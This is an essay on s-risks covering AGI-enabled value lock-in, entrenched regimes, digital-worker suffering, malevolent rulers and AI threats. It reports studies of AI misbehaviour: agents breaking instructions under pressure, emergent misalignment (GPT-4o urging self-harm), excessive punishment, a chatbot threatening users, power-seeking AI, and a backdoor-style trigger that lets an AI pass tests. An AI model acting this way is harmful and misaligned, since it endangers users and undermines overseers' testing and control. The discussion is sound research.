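Tarsney's example is extinction, but the model also works for other lasting differences. We can use it to compare the society in which one person in a million is miserable with the same society without the misery, counting each year of misery as the loss of one healthy year. If a million dollars shifts the odds by the same 2 × 10^−14, every figure in the table becomes a million times smaller. With settlement, spending on the far future then does more expected good than the near-term alternative only when the rate of nullifying events is below about four in a million per year, or 0.04% per century. The 0.1% exit rate in the earlier example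 is above that limit, even before we add the chance of falling into the state later. Without settlement, spending on the far future does less expected good whatever the rate of nullifying events, because a million dollars prevents less than a month of misery in expectation.

If everyone in the society were miserable, Tarsney's original thresholds would apply again. A moral view that gives a year of severe suffering more weight than a year of healthy life would also relax the requirement, as would a less pessimistic estimate of what the money can do. On the pessimistic estimate, the case for preventing a bad state in which only a small share of the population is miserable holds only if civilisation spreads beyond the Solar System and the state lasts at least 250,000 years on average.

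## What could make a bad state last

No government has lasted close to 250,000 years. The Aztec empire ruled for about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years. Anyone who thinks a bad state of the world could last that long has to explain why its rulers would avoid what brought down earlier ones.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest explanation. It depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They use "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-term future was once wide open, but now only a much smaller set of outcomes is realistically possible. Human extinction is one example. Another is global value lock-in, after which nobody with power holds, or is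 at all likely to adopt, values outside a narrow range.

A lock-in can occur even when change remains possible. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill points out that some of the central cases involve rulers who could change their minds and reform society, but never will.

### Why regimes and values have changed

Outsiders have conquered many regimes and unsettled others by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Every regime's leaders eventually die, and their successors may want different things. New technology also shifts values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, people rebel, and they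 often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside.

It is unclear how much the deaths of leaders help to prevent a bad state from lasting. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

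Adding up the risks helps explain Sandberg's result. Suppose that each year a regime has a 1% chance of ending through a failed succession, 2% through revolt and 2% through invasion. Abolishing death would remove the succession risk, lowering the total from 5% to 4% and lengthening the regime's expected life from 20 years to 25. To last for millions of years, a regime would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, because the largest remaining one limits how long it survives.

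### Keeping an exact record of values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let people preserve a detailed record of their values, build institutions that faithfully act on it, and protect those institutions from disruption.

People can already influence later generations through writing, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had discussed difficult cases at length with an institution's founders. The founders could use it to preserve almost any goal, such as keeping decisions democratic, honouring a particular religion or doing what a certain group of people would have wanted.

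Digital records can also avoid the gradual corruption that affects stories and manuscripts. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, independently of the others, and a computer resets them all to the majority value every year. With three copies, the majority goes wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 35 copies, a record of 10^15 bits has less than a 1% chance of acquiring even one error in a billion years. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

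This calculation fails if one event damages all the copies at once, as a meteor would if they were in the same building. An institution could therefore store copies of its records, and of the AI systems it needs to rebuild itself, across the Earth and later on other planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

### Acting on the record faithfully

An institution also needs AI systems that pursue its recorded goals. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, its values would only have to be close to those of the institution's founders, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competitors. If people build very capable AI without solving the problem, they expect misaligned systems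 to end up in charge, an outcome that could also be permanent.

Even an aligned system's values might change as it learns. Human values seem tied to habits of thought and intuitions that experience alters, and the same may be true of AGI. Error correction can't prevent these changes, because they result from the system working properly.

The institution could instead restart an original copy whenever it faced a difficult decision. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Several copies could hear the same arguments in different orders and vote. Other copies, with less exposure to new ideas, could supervise the systems that do the daily work, and the institution could often reset those systems to a tested state. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and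 technological progress.

### Preventing disruption

The last part of the argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. If loyal AI systems do all the essential work, soldiers can't mutiny and workers can't bring the institution down by striking. The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a long way. They doubt such close surveillance would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into unsettled space.

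Natural disasters pose little threat on this timescale. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because dust blocks the sunlight crops need, and machines that run on nuclear power don't need crops.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about records and disruption as solid and the one about faithful AI as less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Over billions or trillions of years, it would also have to travel through space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

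The best-supported case involves the fewest beings, which is a difficulty for the s-risk argument. A million years is longer than the 250,000 years that Tarsney's pessimistic figures require, but those figures also require civilisation to spread to other stars, which a stagnant civilisation on Earth would not do.

### How temporary power could become permanent

MacAskill describes several other technologies that would help rulers entrench themselves. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation, whether digital or biological, to share their values, and they would not need to spy on subjects who sincerely approved of the regime. People might even alter their own minds. A zealot, for example, might choose to become incapable of doubt. And once inventors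 have discovered nearly everything they can, new technology will stop upsetting the balance of power.

None of this has to exist when a ruler first takes power. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who can keep power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator can use it to make the regime permanent. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

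Whether a regime can last for millions of years depends on how quickly its risk of collapse falls. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years and the same chance in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. It has roughly a one in six chance of lasting a million years and a 6% chance of lasting a billion. If the chance of falling also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. By contrast, a regime with a constant 0.1% chance of falling per century has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. The first two cases therefore assume a dictator who keeps making the regime more secure, which real dictators have rarely managed for long.

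### Dividing up space

A bad state could also last without a world government. If different groups settle different parts of space and none can conquer the others, each can run its own territory as it likes. International relations scholars call a situation defence-dominant when territory is much easier to hold than to take. On Earth, such periods have ended when attackers found new weapons. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems could remain defence-dominant even after technology has stopped advancing. Attackers would have to hit precise targets across light-years, while defenders could surround themselves with dust or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted to seize.

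In a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) explains an AI researcher's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. A large enough laser could destroy a planet in microseconds and without warning. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the attackers aim at where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and it has another 2.5 million years to move before the beam arrives. Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer, but the defenders may have up to 250,000 years' warning and need only nudge them off course. Invading ships have to slow down, which makes them easy to see.

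These advantages are much smaller between neighbouring stars. Over four light-years, the attackers' information is eight years old when the beam arrives, and the defenders get about five months' warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light. The analysis is therefore better evidence for stable borders between galaxies than between star systems. Wiblin also notes that the defenders must have spread out and prepared, since a young civilisation clustered around a few planets would be an easy target. Viewers objected that a much richer attacker could overwhelm the defences with numbers, and that the analysis assumes no surprising new weapons or engines.

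If the borders do hold, a great deal depends on who first gets the territory, which might go to the first arrivals, the highest bidders at an auction or whoever a treaty favours. MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin soon after AGI. Launching a small spacecraft towards every star system in the Milky Way, and towards every galaxy beyond it, would probably use no more than a few hours of the Sun's energy output. With borders fixed, groups that were cruel or indifferent to suffering would keep their share of space. Neighbours could offer these groups something in return for treating their inhabitants better, but could not easily force them to change.

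### Whether AI systems would keep their goals

Current AI does not follow its instructions very reliably. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions under pressure that appealed to a competing value, such as security. This is limited evidence about future systems, because an institution could select them for stability and reset them often. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that AI already helps to develop its successors, so each generation would have to build the same guarantee of stability into the next, and resets don't solve that problem.

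The safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose also have gaps. Majority votes correct random drift, but if every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, the same bad argument may persuade them all. Tests can't cover every situation. An AI could behave well until it sees the factors of some enormous number, which it could easily check but its testers could not compute. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever they face a new situation, and using tools to read their internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eliminate the drift it wanted to avoid.

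In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik is less confident. Tomasik agrees that agents with goals have strong reasons to protect them, but thinks doing so would be very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones, and leaves open whether an advanced civilisation would succeed. Even if it did, the values it finally locked in might be very different from ours.

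Suffering on the scale of an s-risk could continue even as a society's values drift. The society could change its religion, laws and rulers many times and still mistreat the same kinds of beings, as long as nobody with enough power came to care about them. Factory farms, for example, operate under very different governments. Indifference may therefore be easier to sustain than a precise set of values.

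AI might also seize power for its own ends. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so most advanced AI agents would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money also helps with most human goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. For AI to be a catastrophic threat, it would have to want power enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and explained why that would be wrong.

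Thorstad also criticises a mathematical result that most possible sets of goals favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a vast network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. If that is absurd, we can learn little about what real agents will want by counting possible goals.

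Thorstad's bank example shows that usefulness alone isn't enough, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model understands the moral objection, not how a more capable system would act on its own. A human dictator could also use AI to stay in power, even if the AI had no ambitions of its own.

Competition could also prevent any one set of values from lasting. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the 2025 essay, asked why several immortal institutions with conflicting values wouldn't fight, with natural selection determining the outcome. A single dominant power or secure borders would prevent this, but without either the objection seems right. Continued competition might not make the world kinder, however. Tomasik (2014), in *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?*, argues that competition often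 rewards the pursuit of power over ethical behaviour, and that benevolent goals would be hard to maintain over cosmic timescales.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is possible and say much less about how likely it is. They accept that hardly anyone may want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise. People might also come to similar moral views after enough reflection, in which case early events would matter less.

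Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why people might choose stability. AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that institutions would need to be far more stable just to last through their leaders' lifetimes. Once leaders had paid for surveillance and treaty enforcement, making the system last much longer might cost little extra. Finnveden and colleagues see agreement between rivals as a bigger obstacle than cost.

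They also argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Society could avoid this only if the chance became permanently tiny, which would itself be a kind of stability. This is a good reason to expect some features of society to settle eventually, but we can't infer from it when this will happen or whether the result will be bad.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. Most of that reduction would come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives lock-in this century at least as high a probability as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model. Both include good and mediocre lock-ins as well as terrible ones, so the probability of a lasting s-risk must be lower.

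### When the technology might arrive

In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2059. That forecast is now largely outdated. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. MacAskill's summary also gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, would begin within ten years.

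Some forecasts have since become much shorter. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month.

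On either view, many people alive today would live to see AI with the abilities that lock-in requires. Finnveden and colleagues warn that making such systems stable enough might take longer. But if temporary power can become permanent, who holds power when AGI arrives may matter more than when permanence becomes possible.

### Which lasting states would contain great suffering

Most of the states that could last would not be s-risks. Some would simply waste most of what the future could offer.

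| Lasting state | How much suffering to expect |
|---|---|
| A stagnant world government on Earth | Limited by the size of the population, even if life is hard |
| A dictatorship whose subjects are designed to be content | Perhaps little among the subjects, but possibly a great deal among beings the ruler ignores |
| A civilisation that builds endless temples to its god | Little, unless the builders can suffer |
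| A settled galaxy that permanently denies digital minds any protection | Possibly enormous, if those minds can suffer and their work or treatment is painful |
| A galactic empire under a sadistic ruler | Possibly enormous, because the ruler wants it |

MacAskill argues that people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, so rulers may be more likely to be cruel than if they were chosen at random. In most of the other cases, the amount of suffering depends on whether the society contains many beings who can suffer but whom nobody in power has a reason to protect.

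The methods that keep an institution stable could themselves cause suffering. Finnveden and colleagues describe AI systems that an institution constantly resets, questions and tests in simulated crises. They acknowledge that doing this to human minds would be seriously wrong, and that if the AI systems are sentient, the institution could be a moral catastrophe. They also think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment doesn't harm. But an institution would have to care enough to find out, and founders with otherwise decent values might never consider whether the AI systems are being harmed.

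## How suffering on an astronomical scale could come about

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes incidental, agential and natural s-risks. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause astronomical suffering, and the people or AI systems in charge either don't care or won't make sacrifices to avoid it. For example, an institution whose founders never asked whether its AI systems could suffer could harm them on an astronomical scale as a by-product of keeping itself stable. An agential s-risk arises when someone wants to cause harm. A natural s-risk arises when beings suffer without any powerful agent's involvement, as wild animals do.

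Baumann offers the scenarios in each category as informed guesses, and thinks they might together cover only a small fraction of s-risks. Scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and we may be no better at foreseeing the technology that matters most. Vivid scenarios also tend to seem more likely than they are, so it helps to check which steps in each one have a precedent.

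### Factory farming as a precedent

People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Shoppers want cheap meat, and a farmer who crowds animals into sheds can sell it for less than one who gives them space. Baumann concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough to cause suffering on this scale.

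Factory farming is too small to count as an s-risk, but it shows that suffering can continue for decades as a side effect of pursuing other goals, even in societies where most people disapprove of cruelty to animals.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses a more hopeful view from Ben West, who argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People built factory farms for efficiency, and could close them for the same reason if meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves in this way. On this view, an efficient civilisation causes suffering only where the cheapest method hurts someone, and better technology increases the number of painless methods available. West accepts that technology could also make painful methods cheaper, so the argument doesn't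 rule out vast suffering.

### Digital workers

One much-discussed incidental s-risk is that a civilisation could use digital minds as cheap labour. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) imagine trillions of these minds working under terrible conditions.

A worker that feels pain might be easier to build than one that doesn't. Pain steers the behaviour of a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make an agent avoid harm. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might therefore give the capacity for pain to its worker robots and to the smaller programs that carry out its plans. Researchers call such programs suffering subroutines.

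The same superintelligence might leave out joy. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which help individuals gain skills and friends. A ruler who wants obedient workers can use fear, but may see no benefit in letting them gain resources of their own. The result could be a population that feels much distress and almost no happiness.

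Competition could have a similar effect even if nobody planned it. Bostrom has pointed out that anxious minds might do more work than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human minds to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast relies on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. Otherwise, an owner who treats digital workers kindly may lose business to one who doesn't.

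Even an AI that aims to prevent suffering might accept this outcome. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose a classical utilitarian AI uses this estimate and would need a year to design workers that feel no pain. The delay would mean about 3 × 10^21 fewer lives. If those lives would have been happy, the AI would start at once with workers that suffer, unless their suffering outweighed the lost happiness.

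Slavery is the closest human precedent for mass suffering among digital workers. Ships carried nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic to work for people who mostly wanted their labour and gave little or no moral weight to their suffering. Everything specific to digital workers is conjecture. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that strengthening certain internal patterns makes language models express pain, but nobody knows whether they feel any. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely if minds that work without suffering turn out to be very easy to design. If they are difficult to design, preventing the suffering would require laws, or owners who care enough to pay for the alternative.

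### Simulations that contain sentient beings

A civilisation can simulate a complicated system to predict how it will behave. Today's simulations are too crude to raise concerns about suffering within them. DiGiovanni argues that many different civilisations would have reason to run more detailed simulations, because these would give better forecasts, and that enough detail might create sentient beings.

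For example, a civilisation that wants to know what kinds of aliens it could meet might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to see which species build spaceships. Each run might include countless generations of animals that starve, fall ill and get eaten. The researchers could not remove the pain without changing the result, because pain affects which animals survive.

An AI might also study human psychology by simulating people, putting them in various situations and deleting them afterwards. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could happen if an AI had no concern for suffering, or if its designers taught it to care only about humans or very similar minds.

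Entertainment could also create sentient beings. Players of current games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and because the characters feel nothing, nobody objects. If a billion people each killed a thousand sentient characters a year, they would kill a trillion annually, about 14 times the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020. West cites such games as a case where efficiency might fail to remove suffering.

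Scientists experiment on animals and have experimented on people without their consent, so there is a precedent for researchers accepting suffering in order to gain knowledge, but none for a simulation that contains a sentient being. A civilisation might also find that rough models answer its questions just as well, in which case it would have little reason to run detailed ones.

### Wildlife on other planets

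People who love nature might want to spread it to other planets. They could terraform a planet (make it habitable) and stock it with plants and animals. Or they could send microbes to lifeless worlds and let them evolve, a proposal known as directed panspermia. Unless someone intervened, any animals on those worlds would face the same hunger, disease and predators as animals on Earth. DiGiovanni reasons that each new living planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history.

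Microbes lived on Earth for roughly three billion years before animals appeared, so panspermia might cause no suffering for an extremely long time. Transplanting whole ecosystems, by contrast, would cause suffering immediately.

The suffering of wild animals on Earth is well documented, but it is doubtful that a civilisation would have a motive to spread wildlife beyond Earth. A civilisation interested in production or happy lives could get either more efficiently from digital minds. DiGiovanni replies that digital minds would not satisfy people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake. Such people might also object to relieving the animals' suffering, because that would disturb nature.

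### Cruel and vengeful rulers

An agential s-risk requires someone who wants others to suffer and has enough power to bring it about. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe these actors using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (taking pleasure in others' pain). Each is a matter of degree, and someone who scores high on one tends to score high on the others.

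After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. Mao and Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. All three eventually died, and none of them ruled the world. Althaus and Baumann imagine a similar ruler who could use loyal AI to control the world and mind uploading to escape death, which would leave nobody to keep the ruler's sadism in check.

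It is less clear how much of the harm these rulers did came from their personalities. Violent ideologies and collapsing states also contributed, and historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm while overlooking it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase wars, extremism and other broad dangers "fairly weak", and are only somewhat confident of the connection.

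Such people are also hard to recognise. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners, and those with enough self-control and charm to avoid being caught have no reason to seek a diagnosis. Political leaders can misjudge them too. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, then added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". *What is malevolence?* points out that people with dark traits can also have moral convictions, so a sincere idealist may still be dangerous.

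Many ordinary people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others, and hostility between groups strengthens this belief. A ruler could therefore be vengeful without having an unusual personality. Even the cruellest punishments have so far ended when the victim died, but Sotala and Gloor describe a civilisation that uses advanced technology to keep criminals alive indefinitely and torture them.

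Punishment alone would not easily cause suffering on an astronomical scale, because a ruler who punished only real offenders would run out of them. The ruler would need a vast population to punish, or would have to create victims. Sotala and Gloor suggest one way that astronomical suffering could come about without a single tyrant. The makers of the first superintelligence might tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of today's eight billion people were a committed sadist, about 8,000 sadists would each rule a world whose inhabitants had no protection.

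There is strong historical evidence that people act out of cruelty and revenge. It is conjecture that someone with these motives will gain lasting control of enough resources to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and that no institution or rival will be able to stop them.

### AI systems that learn spite

An AI could come to want others to suffer even if nobody intended it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and hurting a rival sometimes scores well. Suppose two AI agents compete for points, and the developers keep copying whichever finishes with more. When the agents are tied, one learns an action that loses it one point and loses its rival three. This puts it two points ahead, so the developers copy it. After many rounds, the surviving agents may harm others whenever they can. Althaus and Baumann note that sadism and psychopathy evolved in some humans, which suggests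 that these traits were advantageous in certain circumstances, and similar pressures could act on AI.

A model might also learn vengefulness from the human writing in its training data. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier empirical work concentrated on conflict, but its *Model Persona Research Agenda* says the group now gives more attention to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. The group would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious. The agenda also says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

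### Experiments on punishment and spite in AI models

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on punishment that compared 4,068 agents based on four language models with 1,017 people. One player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points of their own sees the result. The observer can give up points to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing, and the number required varies from 0 to 9.

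All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person had an even chance of punishing, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%.

People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rose sharply when an equal division became 16 points to 14, but they punished a 20–10 division about as readily as a 16–14 one. The price also affected them less. In a follow-up experiment, asking participants to report their emotions increased punishment, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in humans.

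The result resembles the retributive pathway more closely than sadism, because the models punished trivial offences severely, almost regardless of how many points they lost by doing so. It is not evidence of sadism, since the punisher in this game gives up points to enforce fairness, which most people would admire in moderation. The two models that reason step by step were more sensitive to the loss of points than the other two, and all four are old by current standards.

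*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether nine models keep public promises in six games. On average, the rate at which models broke promises in ways that left both themselves and the group worse off ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Most of these cases came from two games, and two others had none. A general wish to do harm should have appeared more evenly across the games, so the models may have misjudged the two games with the most cases.

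Other experiments change a model's training and look for hostility afterwards. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known example in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers trained GPT-4o further on only insecure computer code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity, although the prompts had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

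Domingues and colleagues repeated this kind of training with eight models and 13 datasets, and tested the resulting models on 3,202 questions and prompts. Control versions trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no emergent misalignment. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour can misbehave in very different ways. That matters for s-risks, because a model that gives careless medical advice and one that expresses hatred of humanity could receive the same score. Their test covers eight kinds of behaviour, including hostility to humans, but has no separate measure of sadism or spite.

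The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure and insecure code. Asked to complete the same sentence, the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun". Seven other models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no such difference.

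*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in models trained on different kinds of text about AI. The later training that turns a model into an assistant removed most of the differences between them. Psychopathy scores remained higher in some versions, but the results were inconclusive.

These experiments make it plausible that ordinary training methods could accidentally produce hostile behaviour. They don't show a stable desire for suffering, let alone one that would survive in a far more capable system. An AI with such a desire would also need enough power to act on it.

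### The near miss

Most goals an AI might have don't concern suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone and might create subroutines that suffer in the process, but it would have no reason to seek suffering for its own sake. If designers instead give an AI values that concern sentient beings and get them almost right, a small mistake could make it pursue suffering deliberately. This scenario is known as a near miss.

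OpenAI made a harmless version of this mistake in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly but, as DiGiovanni recounts, a bug made the model produce that text instead. This training gives each output a score and adjusts the model to raise the score. Reversing the sign of the score turns −5 into +5, so the worst output gets the highest score, while what the system has learned about people's preferences remains intact.

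The same reversal would be catastrophic in a superintelligence that had learned a full account of human values. If V measures how good the world is by human standards, an AI that maximises V might create a utopia, but one that maximises −V would create the worst world it could. A better understanding of what people value would help it choose more accurately what they dread. An AI that knew nothing about suffering could not make this mistake, which is why Sotala and Gloor discuss a proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values.

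A complete reversal may be the easiest kind of near miss to catch, since an AI that did the opposite of what its designers wanted would fail almost any test. Subtler errors could go undetected for longer. For example, an AI might try to fill the universe with happy minds but measure happiness by smiles, and so create vast numbers of minds that smile while in agony.

An AI could also give too much weight to values that people have actually held. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that learned its values from history might put similar concerns ahead of preventing suffering, or even learn to glorify suffering.

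The OpenAI bug is good evidence that programmers can reverse a goal by accident. Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of something similar. According to one contested explanation, the extra training strengthens a hostile character that the model already learned to represent. Nobody has observed an AI that pursues suffering because it nearly acquired the right values, and it is conjecture that such an AI could pass its tests and then gain control.

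### Threats and conflict

Someone can also cause suffering deliberately without enjoying it. For example, an AI that wants more resources could threaten to create a vast number of minds in agony unless a second AI, which cares about sentient beings, hands over some of its territory. The threat works only because the second AI cares, and the more it cares, the more the first can demand. The first AI would also have a reason to design minds that suffer as intensely as possible for the energy they use, since this would make the threat stronger.

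Nobody suffers if the target of a threat gives in. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat uses up resources and gains no territory, so two rational parties should apparently be able to avoid that outcome. DiGiovanni acknowledges that an AI would have an incentive to avoid it, but argues that the well-studied causes of war between rational humans would also apply to AI systems.

One of these causes is that neither side can be sure what the other will do. In the following example, the target loses 10 units if it gives in, and the suffering is as bad for it as losing 100.

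| | The threat is a bluff | The threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | Target loses 10 | Target loses 10 |
| The target refuses | Nobody loses anything | Target loses 100, and the threatener loses the cost of carrying out the threat |

The target should refuse if it thinks the threat has less than a 10% chance of being real. If only one threat in 20 is real, the target loses 5 units on average by refusing and 10 by giving in. It therefore refuses every time, and one threat in 20 ends in disaster even though the target has made no mistake. A serious threatener can't prove its intent through assurances, because a bluffer can give the same ones.

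Another cause is that the parties can't make binding promises. A target that gives in once shows that threats work, so the threatener may come back. If the target expects ten more demands of the same size, it would lose 110 units in total by giving in. If refusing would end the demands, it is the better choice even when the target is certain the threat is real. Both parties would gain from a single concession with a guarantee of no further threats, but only if the target could rely on the guarantee.

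A threatener may carry out a threat even after the target has refused and it can no longer change the target's decision, because a reputation for following through will make later threats more effective. It may also have set up a machine to carry out the threat automatically. The target has a similar reason to commit to never giving in, since this would discourage threats. If each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the threat is carried out. Two drivers heading straight for each other can crash in the same way if each has locked the steering wheel to force the other to swerve.

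Wars and kidnappings show that people do carry out threats at great cost to everyone involved. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people are more willing to make threats and probably less interested in peaceful bargaining, so conflicts involving them are more likely to end badly. It is conjecture that AI systems would fight this way or use suffering as a weapon. AI systems might be better than humans at avoiding conflict, for example if each could inspect the other's program to verify what it would do. But a program can be too complicated to check, and an AI might show its rival a false one.

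### Suffering that nobody relieves

Natural s-risks are those that would arise without anyone causing them. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets capable of supporting life, and some of them might have animals that starve and fall ill as animals on Earth do. If such planets are common and nobody helps the animals, the total suffering could be astronomical.

Baumann considers this less worrying than the other categories. We have found no sign of alien life, and Baumann sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale to arise. DiGiovanni replies that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't imply that there are no sentient ones. This seems right, since animals without technology would send no signals and we could not detect them from many light-years away, so we can infer little about their number from the lack of evidence.

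Even if our descendants could reach such animals, they might leave them alone because they didn't care, had other priorities or feared making things worse. People today rarely relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, although they could do more with vaccines and contraception. Better forecasting would weaken the fear of making things worse. If people mostly ignore wild animals because they feel powerless, concern might also grow with the ability to help.

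Even if a civilisation settled space to help these animals, it could create new dangers. The ships and resources that let it relieve suffering on other worlds would also give it, or whoever later took control of it, the means to build digital workers, run simulations and threaten its neighbours. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it safer to make future settlers more willing to help than to make settlement more likely.

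## How much weight suffering gets against happiness

Many futures with astronomical suffering would also contain a lot of happiness. A civilisation that settled the galaxy might mistreat one mind in a hundred and give all the others wonderful lives. To judge whether that would be better than a smaller, gentler future or no future at all, we need to know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

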